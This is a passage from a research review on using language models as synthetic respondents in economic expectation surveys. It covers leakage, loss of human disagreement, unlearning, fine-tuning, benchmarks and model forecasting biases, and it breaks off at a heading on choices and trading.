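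*DatedGPT* also estimates how much leakage raises the returns on share portfolios built from models' judgments of company news. The average return was 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) with a model that could not have seen the future and 33.0 with a version that could. For a 4-billion-parameter model from another family, leakage raised the return from 29.6 to 32.7. Most of the return remained without leakage in these two cases, but in a third comparison it was 5.9 without leakage and 9.7 with it, or only about three fifths as high. No such comparison exists for expectation surveys, where it would show directly how much of the match with households depends on later text.

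Some models have much earlier training cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918. It also lists Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and TypewriterLM, trained on English text from before 1913. In principle, such models could answer surveys for periods when nobody ran any. Wu and colleagues tried to do this for the early 1990s with a modern model.

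*Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models trained on older text and modern models represent the past. The instruction-following version of Talkie 1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on older text, scored 87.7 for date fidelity, compared with 13.8 for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. But Moonshot's Kimi K3, a much stronger modern model, scored 94.8. Kimi also scored far higher on knowledge questions, with 94.4 against Talkie's 22.6, while Talkie led on human authenticity, with 32.1 against 24.0. A capable modern model can therefore match a period better than a model trained only on older text, even if its answers sound less like those of people who lived then. It also retains all its knowledge of later periods, so a high date-fidelity score does not rule out leakage.

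### Asking before the answer exists

A live survey avoids the problem of recall, because a model cannot remember next year's inflation rate or the results of a survey that is still under way. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) already tests forecasts this way, by having models estimate economic indicators before the official figures appear. Zarifhonarvar's experiment came close to a live survey by using figures newer than the models' training data, but no group of people answered the same questions at the same time.

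Nakazono (2026), in *Real-Time Inflation Expectations*, registered a comparison that includes such a group. The team at Yokohama City University planned to survey 1,000 Japanese households between 10 and 31 August 2026 and give language models the same questionnaire. Households and models would first give their inflation expectations. A quarter of the households would then learn the Bank of Japan's 2% inflation target, a quarter its inflation forecast and a quarter Japan's population growth rate, while the rest would receive no information. All respondents would then forecast again.

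The population figure is a placebo like Zarifhonarvar's, but this study also compares the models with people. If Japanese households ignore the figure and the models do not, part of the models' apparent learning is not a response to the news. The spread of the final answers is also a registered main outcome, so the study will test for collapse as well as bias.

Registering the plan in advance prevents the researchers from choosing the most flattering comparison afterwards. But one survey in one month cannot show whether models' answers follow people's as inflation rises and falls, as Wu and colleagues claim for 1990 to 2023. Testing that would take repeated live surveys, with the models' answers stored before the human results come out. The registry entry, last updated on 27 July 2026, lists the study as in development, and no results appear to be public yet.

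## Can human disagreement be restored?

Best guesses about people vary less than the people do, whoever makes them, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the shortfall. The variance of a set of answers, which is the square of their standard deviation, is the sum of two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)].

Y is a person's answer, X is what the forecaster knows about that person, and E[Y|X] is the average answer of everyone with the same X. The variance of Y has two parts. The first is how much these averages differ across values of X, and the second is how much people with the same X differ among themselves. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is E[Y|X], so a set of best guesses has only the first part of the variance.

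In the CFO study, GPT-5.4 explained 10% of the variance for executives with no earlier answers and 49% for those with more than three. Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of 16.5 points, and so a variance of 272. If the inputs explain 10% of that variance, the best guesses have a variance of 27 and a standard deviation of 5.2. If they explain 49%, the figures are 133 and 11.6. A perfect forecaster's disagreement ratio is the square root of the share explained, here 0.32 and 0.70.

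The same calculation shows how much of the collapse in inflation surveys is avoidable. In Rillo, demographic traits explain 4.1% of the variation in people's answers. Even a perfect forecaster who knew only those traits would therefore have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, compared with 11.2 for people, which is a ratio of about 0.2. Most of the models in Zarifhonarvar's experiment had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6. A better model could raise that to 2.3, but going further would require more information about each person. Even a forecaster who knew every respondent's usual level and the effect of every month would reach a ratio of only about 0.7, because the two together explain less than half of the variation.

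### A best guess or a plausible answer

To reproduce human disagreement, a researcher can have the model draw an answer at random instead of giving the group average as its best guess. Each possible answer gets the probability it has among people who fit the description, so a set of draws has the full human variance. But a draw's deviation from the average is unrelated to the real person's deviation. The two variances add, so the expected squared error in predicting that person's answer is twice that of the best guess.

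| Method | Standard deviation of the answers | Typical error for one person | Correlation with people's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same average for everyone | 0 | 16.5 | none |
| Best guess, inputs explain 10% | 5.2 | 15.7 | 0.32 |
| Random draw, inputs explain 10% | 16.5 | 22.1 | 0.10 |
| Best guess, inputs explain 49% | 11.6 | 11.8 | 0.70 |
| Random draw, inputs explain 49% | 16.5 | 16.7 | 0.49 |

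Typical error here means the square root of the average squared error. A random draw predicts a person's answer less accurately than the average of the whole sample does, unless the inputs explain at least half of the variance.

Adding noise can match the spread of human answers, but it doesn't reproduce which people hold which beliefs. It leaves group averages unchanged, so if a model's men answer 0.2 points below its women, that gap will remain after a researcher has added enough noise to match the human standard deviation. Drawing new noise in every wave can also make a respondent who was pessimistic last month optimistic this month. A researcher could avoid that by drawing each synthetic respondent's deviation once and keeping it, but chance would still decide who the pessimists were. Raising the temperature has a similar defect. Anesti and colleagues matched the spread of British answers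 that way, but each synthetic person's answers then hardly agreed with one another.

Draws are still the right tool for a question about the whole population, such as how many households expect inflation above 10%. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) goes further, recommending that researchers model the population's whole distribution directly instead of running one agent per person, then assign answers from it to individuals in a consistent way. The computation required does not grow with the number of people, and the distribution does not collapse to a single default answer. The gain appeared in three families of models, but so did a tendency to spread the answers too widely. The paper notes that a distribution can avoid collapse and still be unrealistic, and that individuals' answers still cannot be predicted because the inputs do not determine them.

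### The right spread for the wrong reasons

A model can also match the total spread of human answers while placing the disagreement between the wrong people. Suppose a human survey has two equally large groups whose averages are 4 points apart, with a standard deviation of 10 inside each group. The overall variance is 10² + 2² = 104. If the model's groups are 20 points apart, with a standard deviation of 2 inside each, the overall variance is also 2² + 10² = 104. The disagreement ratio is 1, even though the simulated groups form two opposing camps while the human groups largely overlap.

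Models do err in this direction on some subjects. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models shrank or exaggerated the gaps between groups, depending on the topic, and rarely reproduced which groups differ most. Their answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average. Errors were larger for people with less education or lower incomes, people without work, and racial and ethnic minorities.

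These results rule out a simple correction, such as multiplying every gap by ten because most gaps in Rillo's inflation panel were a tenth of their true size. Ratto found that different models sometimes distort the same group in different ways on the same question, so a factor estimated for one question and one model may be wrong for another.

### Agents with more information

The variance arithmetic implies that giving the model more information about each person should help restore disagreement. In the November 2025 draft of *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, Lin, Sun and Yan (2025) give each household agent, which is a language model, three sources of information, called modules. The first holds personal characteristics, including political affiliation. The second holds the person's prior expectations and perceptions of inflation, unemployment or house prices, taken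 from real surveys. The third collects posts from X. The design also includes random disturbances. Agents that play professional experts also have prior expectations, along with a career profile from official websites or LinkedIn and a module that gathers knowledge through search engines.

Lin and colleagues tested the agents on three studies. In the first, by Peter Andre and colleagues, households and experts said how four hypothetical economic shocks would affect inflation and unemployment. In the second, by Felix Chopra and colleagues, homeowners and renters received information about house prices. In the third, Lin and colleagues used a year of Michigan survey data from before a chosen date, usually the model's knowledge cutoff, to predict the distribution of answers in the 2025 surveys.

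The agents' distributions were closer to the human ones than those of models with ordinary prompts, but the agents still varied less than people did. In their written reasons, the agents recalled considerations selectively, as people do, but they drew on fewer of them and gave less varied explanations of how one economic event causes another.

Lin and colleagues then removed the components one at a time. Prior expectations had the largest effect on the distributions, while personal characteristics, social media posts and expert knowledge mattered more for making the reasoning resemble people's. This fits the arithmetic, but it also means that much of the recovered disagreement was already in the survey data included in the prompt.

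When a survey lacked a personal detail, Lin and colleagues filled it in by random matching or with data that a language model generated. This makes the agents more varied, but a randomly matched detail gives no information about the actual respondent, so it acts as noise. Lin and colleagues present their agents as a complement to human surveys and state that the method cannot replace them.

### Making a model forget

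Ami Dalloul and Pfeifer think a model's answers cluster because it has memorised official inflation figures and published survey averages. In their 2026 working paper, *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?*, they tried to remove this cause. Pfeifer describes the experiments in *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (Towards Data Science, 2026).

In the New York Fed survey, the Michigan survey and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, between 44% and 70% of human answers lay more than three percentage points from the most common answer, while almost none of the answers from the five models tested did. Detailed personas, a date restriction and an instruction not to look up statistics made no difference.

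They then changed the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers inside the model that training sets. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the training text. *Gradient ascent* does the reverse for text that the model should forget, raising the loss until the text becomes improbable. Here the text was the monthly consumer price index and the average expectations from the New York Fed and Michigan surveys. The loss has no upper limit, since every tenfold cut in p adds another 2.3, so gradient ascent can continue indefinitely and damage the model's other abilities. To limit the damage, Dalloul and Pfeifer trained the model in the ordinary way on a second set of examples from survey microdata.

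*Negative preference optimisation* treats the same text as a reply that the model should avoid, and compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self. In its usual form, the loss to be lowered is

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p₀ is the probability under the original model and β is a setting. With β at 1, the loss is 1.39 at the start, 0.19 once the text has become ten times less likely, and 0.02 at a hundred times. The pressure to forget fades as forgetting succeeds, which makes the method gentler than gradient ascent.

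| Share of answers about inflation (%) | Exactly the most common answer | More than 3 points from it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 0 |
| After gradient ascent | 24 | 43 |
| After negative preference optimisation | 37 | 43 |
| People, New York Fed survey, 2020 | | 44 |

Both methods brought the share of distant answers almost exactly to the human level. That measure doesn't capture where the answers beyond three points fall, and the charts show that both versions' answers were still more concentrated than people's and slightly higher on average.

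A second test repeated an experiment on real households with 30,000 synthetic ones, and the two methods gave different results. Before the agents received any information, only the gradient-ascent version came close to people in both the average and the spread of forecasts. However, its highest average forecasts came from college graduates and the top third of incomes, groups that tend to give low forecasts among real people. The original model and the other altered version gave much the same forecast whatever the persona, and revised it by the same amount whichever fact they saw. After gradient ascent, different facts had different effects, and in the largest cluster of agents, 80% of the sample, facts about inflation and monetary policy lowered forecasts by roughly as much as they had among people.

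The treatment results are the best evidence that gradient ascent did more than scatter the answers, since a model that replied at random would not respond to the facts in the right direction. It is less certain that forgetting was responsible. The ordinary training on survey microdata could have taught the model how varied people's answers are, and damage from the ascent could have made its answers more varied. Memory also cannot be the only cause of the collapse in disagreement, because Rillo found little disagreement even for months after a model's training data ended. A fair test would include one model given the same ordinary training without the forgetting, and another made to forget unrelated statistics.

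### Thirty-two tests on American households

Both repairs use prior beliefs and survey microdata. HouseholdBench, which Huang and colleagues published in October 2026, is the broadest test so far of how well models use such records when given plenty of them. It combines 21.7 million observations from six sources: the Consumer Expenditure Survey, the Current Population Survey, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the decennial census, and the Michigan and New York Fed surveys.

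The 32 tasks cover spending, income, work, housing and economic expectations. Eighteen require a number, nine a category such as employed or unemployed, and five a probability. In the 18 baseline tasks, the model receives a household's characteristics, its history and recent economic figures, and predicts the household's next answer. The other 14 add a change in circumstances, such as a tax rebate, a lost job or a higher mortgage rate. The researchers split the data by calendar quarter, so the test data include economic conditions absent from the training data, and scored at most 200 cases per task.

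The study compared thirteen language models, eight from OpenAI and Anthropic and five open ones, with the no-change forecast and XGBoost. The no-change forecast assumes no response when circumstances change. XGBoost learned each task separately from up to 400,000 past cases.

Three of the tasks concern economic expectations.

| Survey | What the model predicts | Age of the earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
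| Michigan | Inflation over the next year, and per year over the next five to ten years | Six to eight months |
| New York Fed | Probabilities of ten ranges of inflation at two horizons, and the chances that unemployment, savings rates and share prices will be higher in a year | One month |
| New York Fed | Inflation over the next year and in the twelve months starting two years ahead, after the person has seen how prices actually moved | Eleven months |

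A respondent's expectations can change a lot in a month. A 66-year-old in the Northeast put 50% on inflation of 2% to 4%, 25% on 4% to 8%, and the rest on higher rates. A month later, the same person put 75% on 4% to 8%, 20% on 2% to 4%, and 5% on 0% to 2%. Huang and colleagues score predictions of such answers by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 for identical answers to 1 for answers with no overlap. Using this person's earlier answer to predict the later one would score 0.55, while the best models averaged 0.139 over all five probability tasks.

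XGBoost and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the best average rank across the three expectation tasks, at 2.0 out of 15. GPT-6 Astra came next at 5.0, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 6.0, while the no-change forecast averaged 10.3. With only three tasks, these averages are uncertain by about one place in either direction. The rankings indicate that the strongest language models use a person's history about as well as XGBoost, which was trained on the survey itself.

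Huang and colleagues' accuracy results do not show that the models reproduce disagreement. They score numerical predictions by absolute error, which is lowest on average when a model predicts the median answer among similar people, so a model can score well even if its answers vary far too little. They also dropped the top and bottom 1% of inflation forecasts in each month of the two numerical expectation tasks, which removes the people with the most extreme forecasts.

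The score for categories partly protects against this because it counts each outcome equally, however rare. In the task on unemployed workers, predicting "unemployed" for everyone is right half the time but scores only 0.22 out of 1, since it gets 0.67 for that outcome and zero for the other two. The leading models came close to predicting this, and missed every worker who left the labour force.

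The models' typical answer is also biased. When asked what share of a permanent 10% rise in income it would spend or donate, the median household answered 5%, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted 30% to 40%. Across the benchmark, overestimates were largest on tasks involving a change in circumstances, where the models predicted stronger reactions than households reported. Adding noise or a wider range of personas would not correct this, because the answers would spread around the wrong centre.

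### Training on real answers

A model can also learn the range of human answers from examples. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3.5-4B (4 billion parameters) and Qwen3.6-27B (27 billion), on 100,702 real answers to the 18 baseline tasks. They used LoRA, which reduces computation by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They excluded the 14 other tasks from training to test whether what the models learned would carry over.

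They then tried *aggregation*, asking the model the same question 16 times and averaging its numerical answers or taking a majority vote on categorical ones. The table gives errors on numerical tasks relative to the no-change forecast.

| Numerical error | Baseline tasks, one answer | Baseline tasks, average of 16 | Changed circumstances, one answer | Changed circumstances, average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
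| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.14 | 1.11 | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuned | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.89 | | 0.86 | |
| XGBoost | 0.84 | | 0.79 | |

With both steps, a small model that a university can run itself did slightly better than Claude Fable 5.1 on the baseline tasks. Huang and colleagues also report that the gains carried over to tasks outside the training. The smaller model did improve on its untrained version in those tasks, but its errors were still 13% larger than those of a forecast that assumes no response at all. Fine-tuning made the larger model worse on those tasks.

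The oddest result in the table is that fine-tuning raised the larger model's error on baseline tasks from 0.96 to 1.00, and yet averaging then brought it down to 0.87. The difference between a guess and a draw explains this well. Fine-tuning rewards a model for giving each answer the probability it has among similar people. If 30% of them said 10%, the model should say 10% about 30% of the time. A single reply from such a model is close to a random draw, with a draw's large error. Averaging K replies cancels most of the random part:

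variance of the averaged answers = R²σ² + (1 − R²)σ²/K,

squared error = (1 − R²)σ² + (1 − R²)σ²/K,

where σ is the human standard deviation and R² the share of variance that the inputs explain. In the earlier example with 49% explained, going from one draw to the average of 16 cuts the typical error from 16.7 to 12.1, and the spread from 16.5 to 11.9. Both figures are then close to those of the best guess.

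Averaging therefore lowers the error by removing the disagreement that fine-tuning added. Before fine-tuning, it lowered the two models' errors on baseline tasks by only 3% and 1%. Averaging two replies from Claude or GPT models changed their numerical errors by less than 0.5%, so those models must have given nearly the same reply each time. After fine-tuning, averaging lowered the error by 13%. The reduction would have been about 27% if single replies had been perfect draws from bell-shaped distributions, so the replies probably still varied less than people's. This may be partly because the researchers ran the Qwen models at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely words.

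Majority voting on category questions shows the narrowing directly. Suppose a worker has a 60% chance of staying unemployed and a 40% chance of finding a job. Single draws predict a job 40% of the time, but a majority of 16 draws does so only about 21% of the time, with ties broken by chance, and rare outcomes nearly disappear. Across all nine category tasks, voting lowered the fine-tuned smaller model's score from 0.410 to 0.384 and the larger one's from 0.406 to 0.386. Averaging is better for getting the most accurate forecast for each household, but single replies are better for simulating a realistic population.

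Huang and colleagues also tested a training loss suited to numbers. The usual loss treats digits as unrelated labels, so when the right answer is 4, it counts 3 as no better than 9. Their alternative adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the reply and the right answer. It lowered numerical errors on baseline tasks by a further 2% to 3%, but most of that gain disappeared after averaging.

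Other studies also suggest that real data help more than clever prompts. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026), a Stanford working paper, predicted people's incomes and how much they would have to be paid to give up various goods. Adding information beyond demographics improved the predictions considerably, and fine-tuning improved them further, but changing the temperature or the prompt made little difference. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) tested 15 models against seven surveys and found preliminary evidence that training on data from the field makes simulated populations more realistic.

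### A small human sample as a correction

Human answers are expensive, so it matters whether fine-tuning is the best use of them. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) compares it with *rectification*, which uses the human answers to correct the estimate after the simulation. In the simplest version, researchers average all the synthetic answers, then add the average gap between human and synthetic answers among the few people they interviewed. If the synthetic answers average 2.5% and the interviewed people answered 1.1 points higher on average than their synthetic versions, the corrected estimate is 3.6%. With a fixed number of human answers, using most of them for rectification and the rest for fine-tuning gave the best results. As few as 100 responses, about 1% of a full survey, brought the bias of estimates for the population and its subgroups below 5%.

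How much the model adds to those 100 interviews again depends on the share of variance it explains, R². With a large synthetic sample and well-scaled predictions, n interviews combined with the model give about the same precision as n/(1 − R²) interviews without it. If the model explains 49% of the variance, 100 interviews are as precise as 196. If it explains 4.1%, the share that demographic traits explain in the New York Fed's inflation data, they are as precise as 104, a gain that hardly justifies the effort.

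Rectification can also correct a measure of disagreement, such as the share of people who expect inflation of 10% or more. Suppose 12 of the 100 interviewed people expect this and none of the synthetic respondents do. The corrected share is 12%, with a standard error of about 3 points, the same as the 100 interviews alone would give.

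## Do models share human biases about prices and markets?

Investors tend to expect high returns after share prices have risen, professional forecasters adjust their forecasts too slowly, and households overestimate inflation. A synthetic respondent has to make errors in the same direction and of roughly the same size, or its answers will misrepresent what people believe.

A model may make the same mistake as people for a different reason. An investor may turn bullish after a rally because their own savings have grown, while a model may do so because its training text is full of bullish commentary. Their answers would agree when a rally had both effects, but could differ after a rally in shares that few households own. The size of the mistake can also differ. GPT-3.5 and the British public both gave food prices too much weight, but GPT-3.5 gave them more.

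### Two tests for biased forecasts

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko proposed the usual test for slow or excessive reactions in 2015. It asks whether forecasters' revisions predict their errors:

actual − F(t) = a + b × [F(t) − F(t−1)] + error,

where F(t) is the current forecast for some future date and F(t−1) is the previous forecast for the same date. If forecasters use news fully, b is zero. A positive b means under-reaction and a negative b means over-reaction.

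Suppose forecasters expected inflation of 2% next year, and news then justifies a forecast of 4%. If they move only to 3%, the revision is 1 point and the error is also 1 point, so b is 1. If they jump to 5%, the revision is 3 points and the error is −1, so b is −1/3. In general, if forecasters make a share K of the justified revision, b is (1 − K)/K.

A positive b for a group's average doesn't prove that anyone in the group is irrational. If each forecaster sees only part of the news, the average moves slowly even when they all make the best use of what they know. This can't explain a slow average among synthetic forecasters who all read the same newspaper.

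The test for extrapolation regresses expected returns on past ones:

expected return = a + b₀R(t) + b₁R(t−1) + b₂R(t−2) + … + error,

where R(t) is the latest period's return. Extrapolators have positive coefficients, usually largest for the most recent periods. This is a mistake only if actual returns do not follow the same pattern, so researchers run the regression on actual returns too. Suppose b₀ is 0.1 for expectations and −0.05 for actual returns. After a month in which shares rise 10%, investors raise their forecast by 1 point, while the return that follows is on average half a point lower. Their forecast is then 1.5 points too high.

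### A model that reads the news

*Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (Bybee, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, for both kinds of error. Bybee drew 300 random articles a month from *The Wall Street Journal* between 1984 and 2021 and showed the model one headline at a time. The prompt used no personas and asked whether the news would increase or decrease a measure such as the S&P 500 share index, with "uncertain" as a third option. Each period's expectation was the number of "increase" answers minus the number of "decrease" answers, divided by their sum.

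The model's expectations for share prices correlated at 0.35 with the monthly AAII survey of individual investors and at 0.59 with the quarterly survey of CFOs. Existing surveys of return expectations correlate with one another about as closely, at 0.43 on average. The model also tended to be optimistic at the wrong times. The last three measures in the table forecast returns, so a rational investor should be more optimistic when they are high.

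| Correlation of expected returns with | GPT-3.5, AAII dates | AAII members | GPT-3.5, CFO dates | CFOs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share returns over the past year | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Dividends relative to prices | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| Consumption relative to wealth | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Return predicted by many indicators together | −0.60 | −0.23 | −0.56 | −0.49 |

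The model's results match the human ones in sign but often differ in size. Compared with AAII members, the model was significantly closer to rational on consumption relative to wealth and significantly further from rational on the combined prediction. For the CFO years, neither the model's nor the executives' correlation with past returns differed significantly from zero, so the evidence of extrapolation comes from the AAII comparison.

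Bybee also reports that the model matches the under-reaction of professional forecasters, but the test is evidence only that the professionals under-reacted. GPT-3.5 predicted directions rather than numbers, so Bybee could not measure its forecast errors, as the standard test requires, and instead correlated the professionals' errors with the model's answers. Across 11 economic series the correlation was 0.14, close to the 0.12 between the professionals' errors and their own forecast revisions. When the model read the headlines as pointing up, the outcome therefore tended to exceed the professionals' forecasts, which suggests that the model's reading contained information the professionals had not yet used.

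The model's answers correlated with the weekly AAII survey at 0.46 from September 2021 to March 2023, after its training data ended, so memory of the surveys does not explain the match.

Bybee's *The Ghost in the Machine* (2023) extends the work with *New York Times* articles going back to 1900 and extracts a measure of "sentiment", the part of the model's expectations that is systematically wrong. Industries whose share prices had soared were more likely to crash if their returns had been moving closely with this sentiment. A simple trading rule based on this finding identified about 80% of the crashes. The 2025 version of the paper keeps these results, according to *Bybee 2025 Discussion* (Chaudhry, 2025), a set of slides by a finance researcher at Ohio State University.

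Bybee told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that the model's written explanations showed a poor grasp of how markets adjust, which he thinks led to its mistakes about returns. Good news about a company's earnings should raise its share price today, leaving no further rise to expect, but the model treated it as a reason for future rises.

People may make the same mistake, or they may expect rising prices to keep rising. Chaudhry points out that these explanations are hard to separate because high returns and good earnings news usually occur together. He suggests giving the model invented headlines that combine high past returns with falling earnings, and the reverse, to see which moves its forecast. He also suggests headlines about celebrity gossip, which contain no economic news, to test whether the model's forecasts are optimistic by default.

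### Which topics drive the forecasts

A model's written explanations may be a poor guide to its biases. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, examined the internal workings of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and found that the concepts driving its forecasts often had little to do with the reasons it gave. This weakens Bybee's diagnosis, which relies on such reasons.

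Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network attached to the model. Inside a language model, each number plays a part in many concepts at once. The autoencoder translates these numbers into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, so that each feature tends to correspond to one concept. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues matched 7,278 of the 131,072 features to 46 economic topics. They then repeated Bybee's exercise on *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2000 to 2021 and calculated how much each feature contributed to each answer:

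contribution = activation × change in log(p(increase)/p(decrease)) per unit of activation,

added up over the words of the article. A feature counts only if the article activates it and it also moves the answer.

The influential topics changed with the question. For the interest rate on top-rated corporate bonds, financial market topics made up 31% of the total contribution, mostly from bonds. For business investment, corporate finance made up 61%, led by investment and capital spending. For consumer spending, the largest group was the wider economy, at 34%, mostly GDP and the central bank's bond purchases. These topics are sensible, but no such scan exists for the people who answer the surveys, so the study cannot show that people reach their forecasts in the same way as the model.

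The small model's answers matched the surveys about as well as GPT-3.5's. Their correlation with professional forecasters' revisions was 0.28 for consumer prices and 0.40 for GDP growth, compared with Bybee's 0.34 and 0.33. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues count 13 of 14 variables as broadly in line with Bybee's results, including the S&P 500, which they compared with the AAII survey. That count is slightly too high, because the correlation for corporate bond rates was −0.02, compared with Bybee's 0.17.

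The model's one clear failure was its forecast of the three-month Treasury bill rate. During the 2008 financial crisis, it predicted that the rate would rise because investors were fleeing to safety, while professional forecasters predicted a fall. The model's reasoning was wrong, since investors who rush into Treasury bills push prices up and rates down. It also overlooked the Federal Reserve's rate cuts. When the researchers turned up the feature for central bank bond purchases, the model predicted a fall. But they already knew the right answer, and a survey researcher working in real time would not know which feature to adjust.

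The scans also showed that instructing the model to be more risk-averse changed many unrelated concepts along with risk aversion. When the instruction was strong enough, the model chose the less valuable of two equally risky projects, which risk aversion cannot justify. A persona may therefore produce a bias unrelated to the trait the researcher wanted to simulate.

### Forecasting from past returns alone

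News articles mix past prices with other information. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, given only past returns, with people on Forcerank, a website where users ranked ten stocks by how well they expected them to do in the coming week. For 1,283 of these contests, they gave GPT-4o the previous twelve weeks of returns for the same stocks, without company names.

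The model's rankings correlated with people's average rankings at 0.28. Both the model and people favoured stocks that had recently risen, although returns tended to reverse from one week to the next. But the model extrapolated differently from people in several respects.

| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the latest week compared with the week before | About 3 times | More than 10 times |
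| Variation in rankings that past returns explain | 4.3% | 35.3% |
| Recent returns with the larger effect | Losses | Gains |
| Charts that lead to higher forecasts | Charts of prices | Charts of returns |

People had other information about the stocks, which explains part of the gap in the second row. The last row compares GPT-4o with participants in an earlier experiment by other researchers.

When Chen, Green and colleagues presented the same figures as changes in companies' cash flow, GPT-4o extrapolated them in much the same way. This suggests a general tendency to continue a series of numbers rather than a belief about the stock market. Investors who extrapolate may instead be following a story about a company or reacting to their own gains. The most effective prompt, which made the model first reflect on a well-known study of extrapolation, reduced the tendency by only about 30%. According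 to a summary of a talk by Green from Princeton BCF, the university's finance centre, the models demonstrate knowledge of the concepts behind the biases they exhibit.

GPT-4o was also too optimistic. Given ten years of monthly returns for 500 cases, it forecast an average return of 2.0% for the next month, compared with a past average of 1.38% and an actual average of 1.12%. It was overconfident too, though much less so than CFOs who answered the same kind of question in earlier surveys. Its 80% ranges contained the actual return only 69% of the time.

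Chen, Green and colleagues also put the AAII's survey question to GPT-4o, giving it the past year's monthly returns on the S&P 500. As with AAII members, the most recent months had the greatest influence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar forecasts, which correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.74 and 0.67. But GPT-4o was much more bullish than AAII members. If a bullish answer counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a bearish one as −1, AAII members averaged 0.065 between 1987 and 2024 and GPT-4o averaged 0.37. On the same scale, GPT-3.5's answers to Bybee's headlines averaged −0.12. The gap between the two models is probably due in part to their prompts, because newspapers report a lot of bad news while share prices have mostly risen. A researcher's choice of source material can therefore affect whether simulated investors are bullish or bearish.

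### How much weight models give to news

A person updating a forecast has to weigh what they already thought against what they have just learned. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, studied this using a Kalman filter, a standard rule for updating an estimate with noisy information. With two pieces of news it reads:

new forecast = prior + K₁ × (personal news − prior) + K₂ × (national news − prior).

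K₁ and K₂ are larger when the news is more reliable. Collecting terms gives the prior a weight of 1 − K₁ − K₂, so the three weights add up to one and the new forecast is a weighted average of the prior and the two pieces of news. Wang and Liu estimated the weights freely and included a term for any interaction between the two pieces.

Wang and Liu told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to act as a 35-year-old managing a household's finances or as the chief executive of a firm. Each persona expected its income or profit to grow by 3%, then learned of a 5% rise or fall in its own income or its firm's performance, and a 5% rise or fall in national GDP. They repeated each combination 30 times, which gave 720 answers. They also tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples of rational updating.

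| Weights in household forecasts | Prior | Personal news | National news | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 2.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 1.02 | 0.62 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 1.59 |
| Rational rule in the training examples | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

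Wang and Liu conclude that the models are irrational in human-like ways, because the weights do not add up to one and personal news gets more weight than national news. They also find that chief executives pay more attention to the national economy than households do. But the executives also gave more weight to their own firm's news and to the prior, so their attention did not simply shift towards the wider economy.

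The wording of the task may explain the large sums. After good news of both kinds, GPT-4o forecast 7.0% on average when answering as a household, although no weighted average of 3%, 5% and 5% can exceed 5%. But a reader could reasonably add an unexpected 5% rise in income to the 3% already expected, and get 8%. DeepSeek-V3 forecast exactly 8% in all 30 trials when answering as a chief executive.

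The weight on the prior is even harder to interpret. Every trial began from the same 3%, so the estimate is the average answer across the four combinations of news, divided by three. For GPT-4o's households, the four averages were 7.02, −4.95, 2.38 and 1.25. Their mean is 1.43, and a third of that is 0.48. A model that reacted more to bad news than to good would therefore seem to neglect its prior. GPT-4o raised its forecast by 4.0 points when all the news was good and lowered it by 8.0 when it was all bad. An experiment that varied the prior could distinguish neglect of the prior from a stronger reaction to bad news.

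Fine-tuning brought the weights on the two kinds of news close to their targets of 0.4 and 0.2 and made answers more uniform. But the weight on the prior overshot its target and ended near one. In three of the four household cases, the fine-tuned model's answers were exactly 6%, 4% and 2%, the results of 3 + 0.4 × personal news + 0.2 × national news. The model had evidently learned to add the news to the old forecast without first discounting that forecast. Neither rule came from people, and Wang and Liu had no human answers to compare with, so their experiment can show how these models update but not whether households update the same way.

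### Choices and trading

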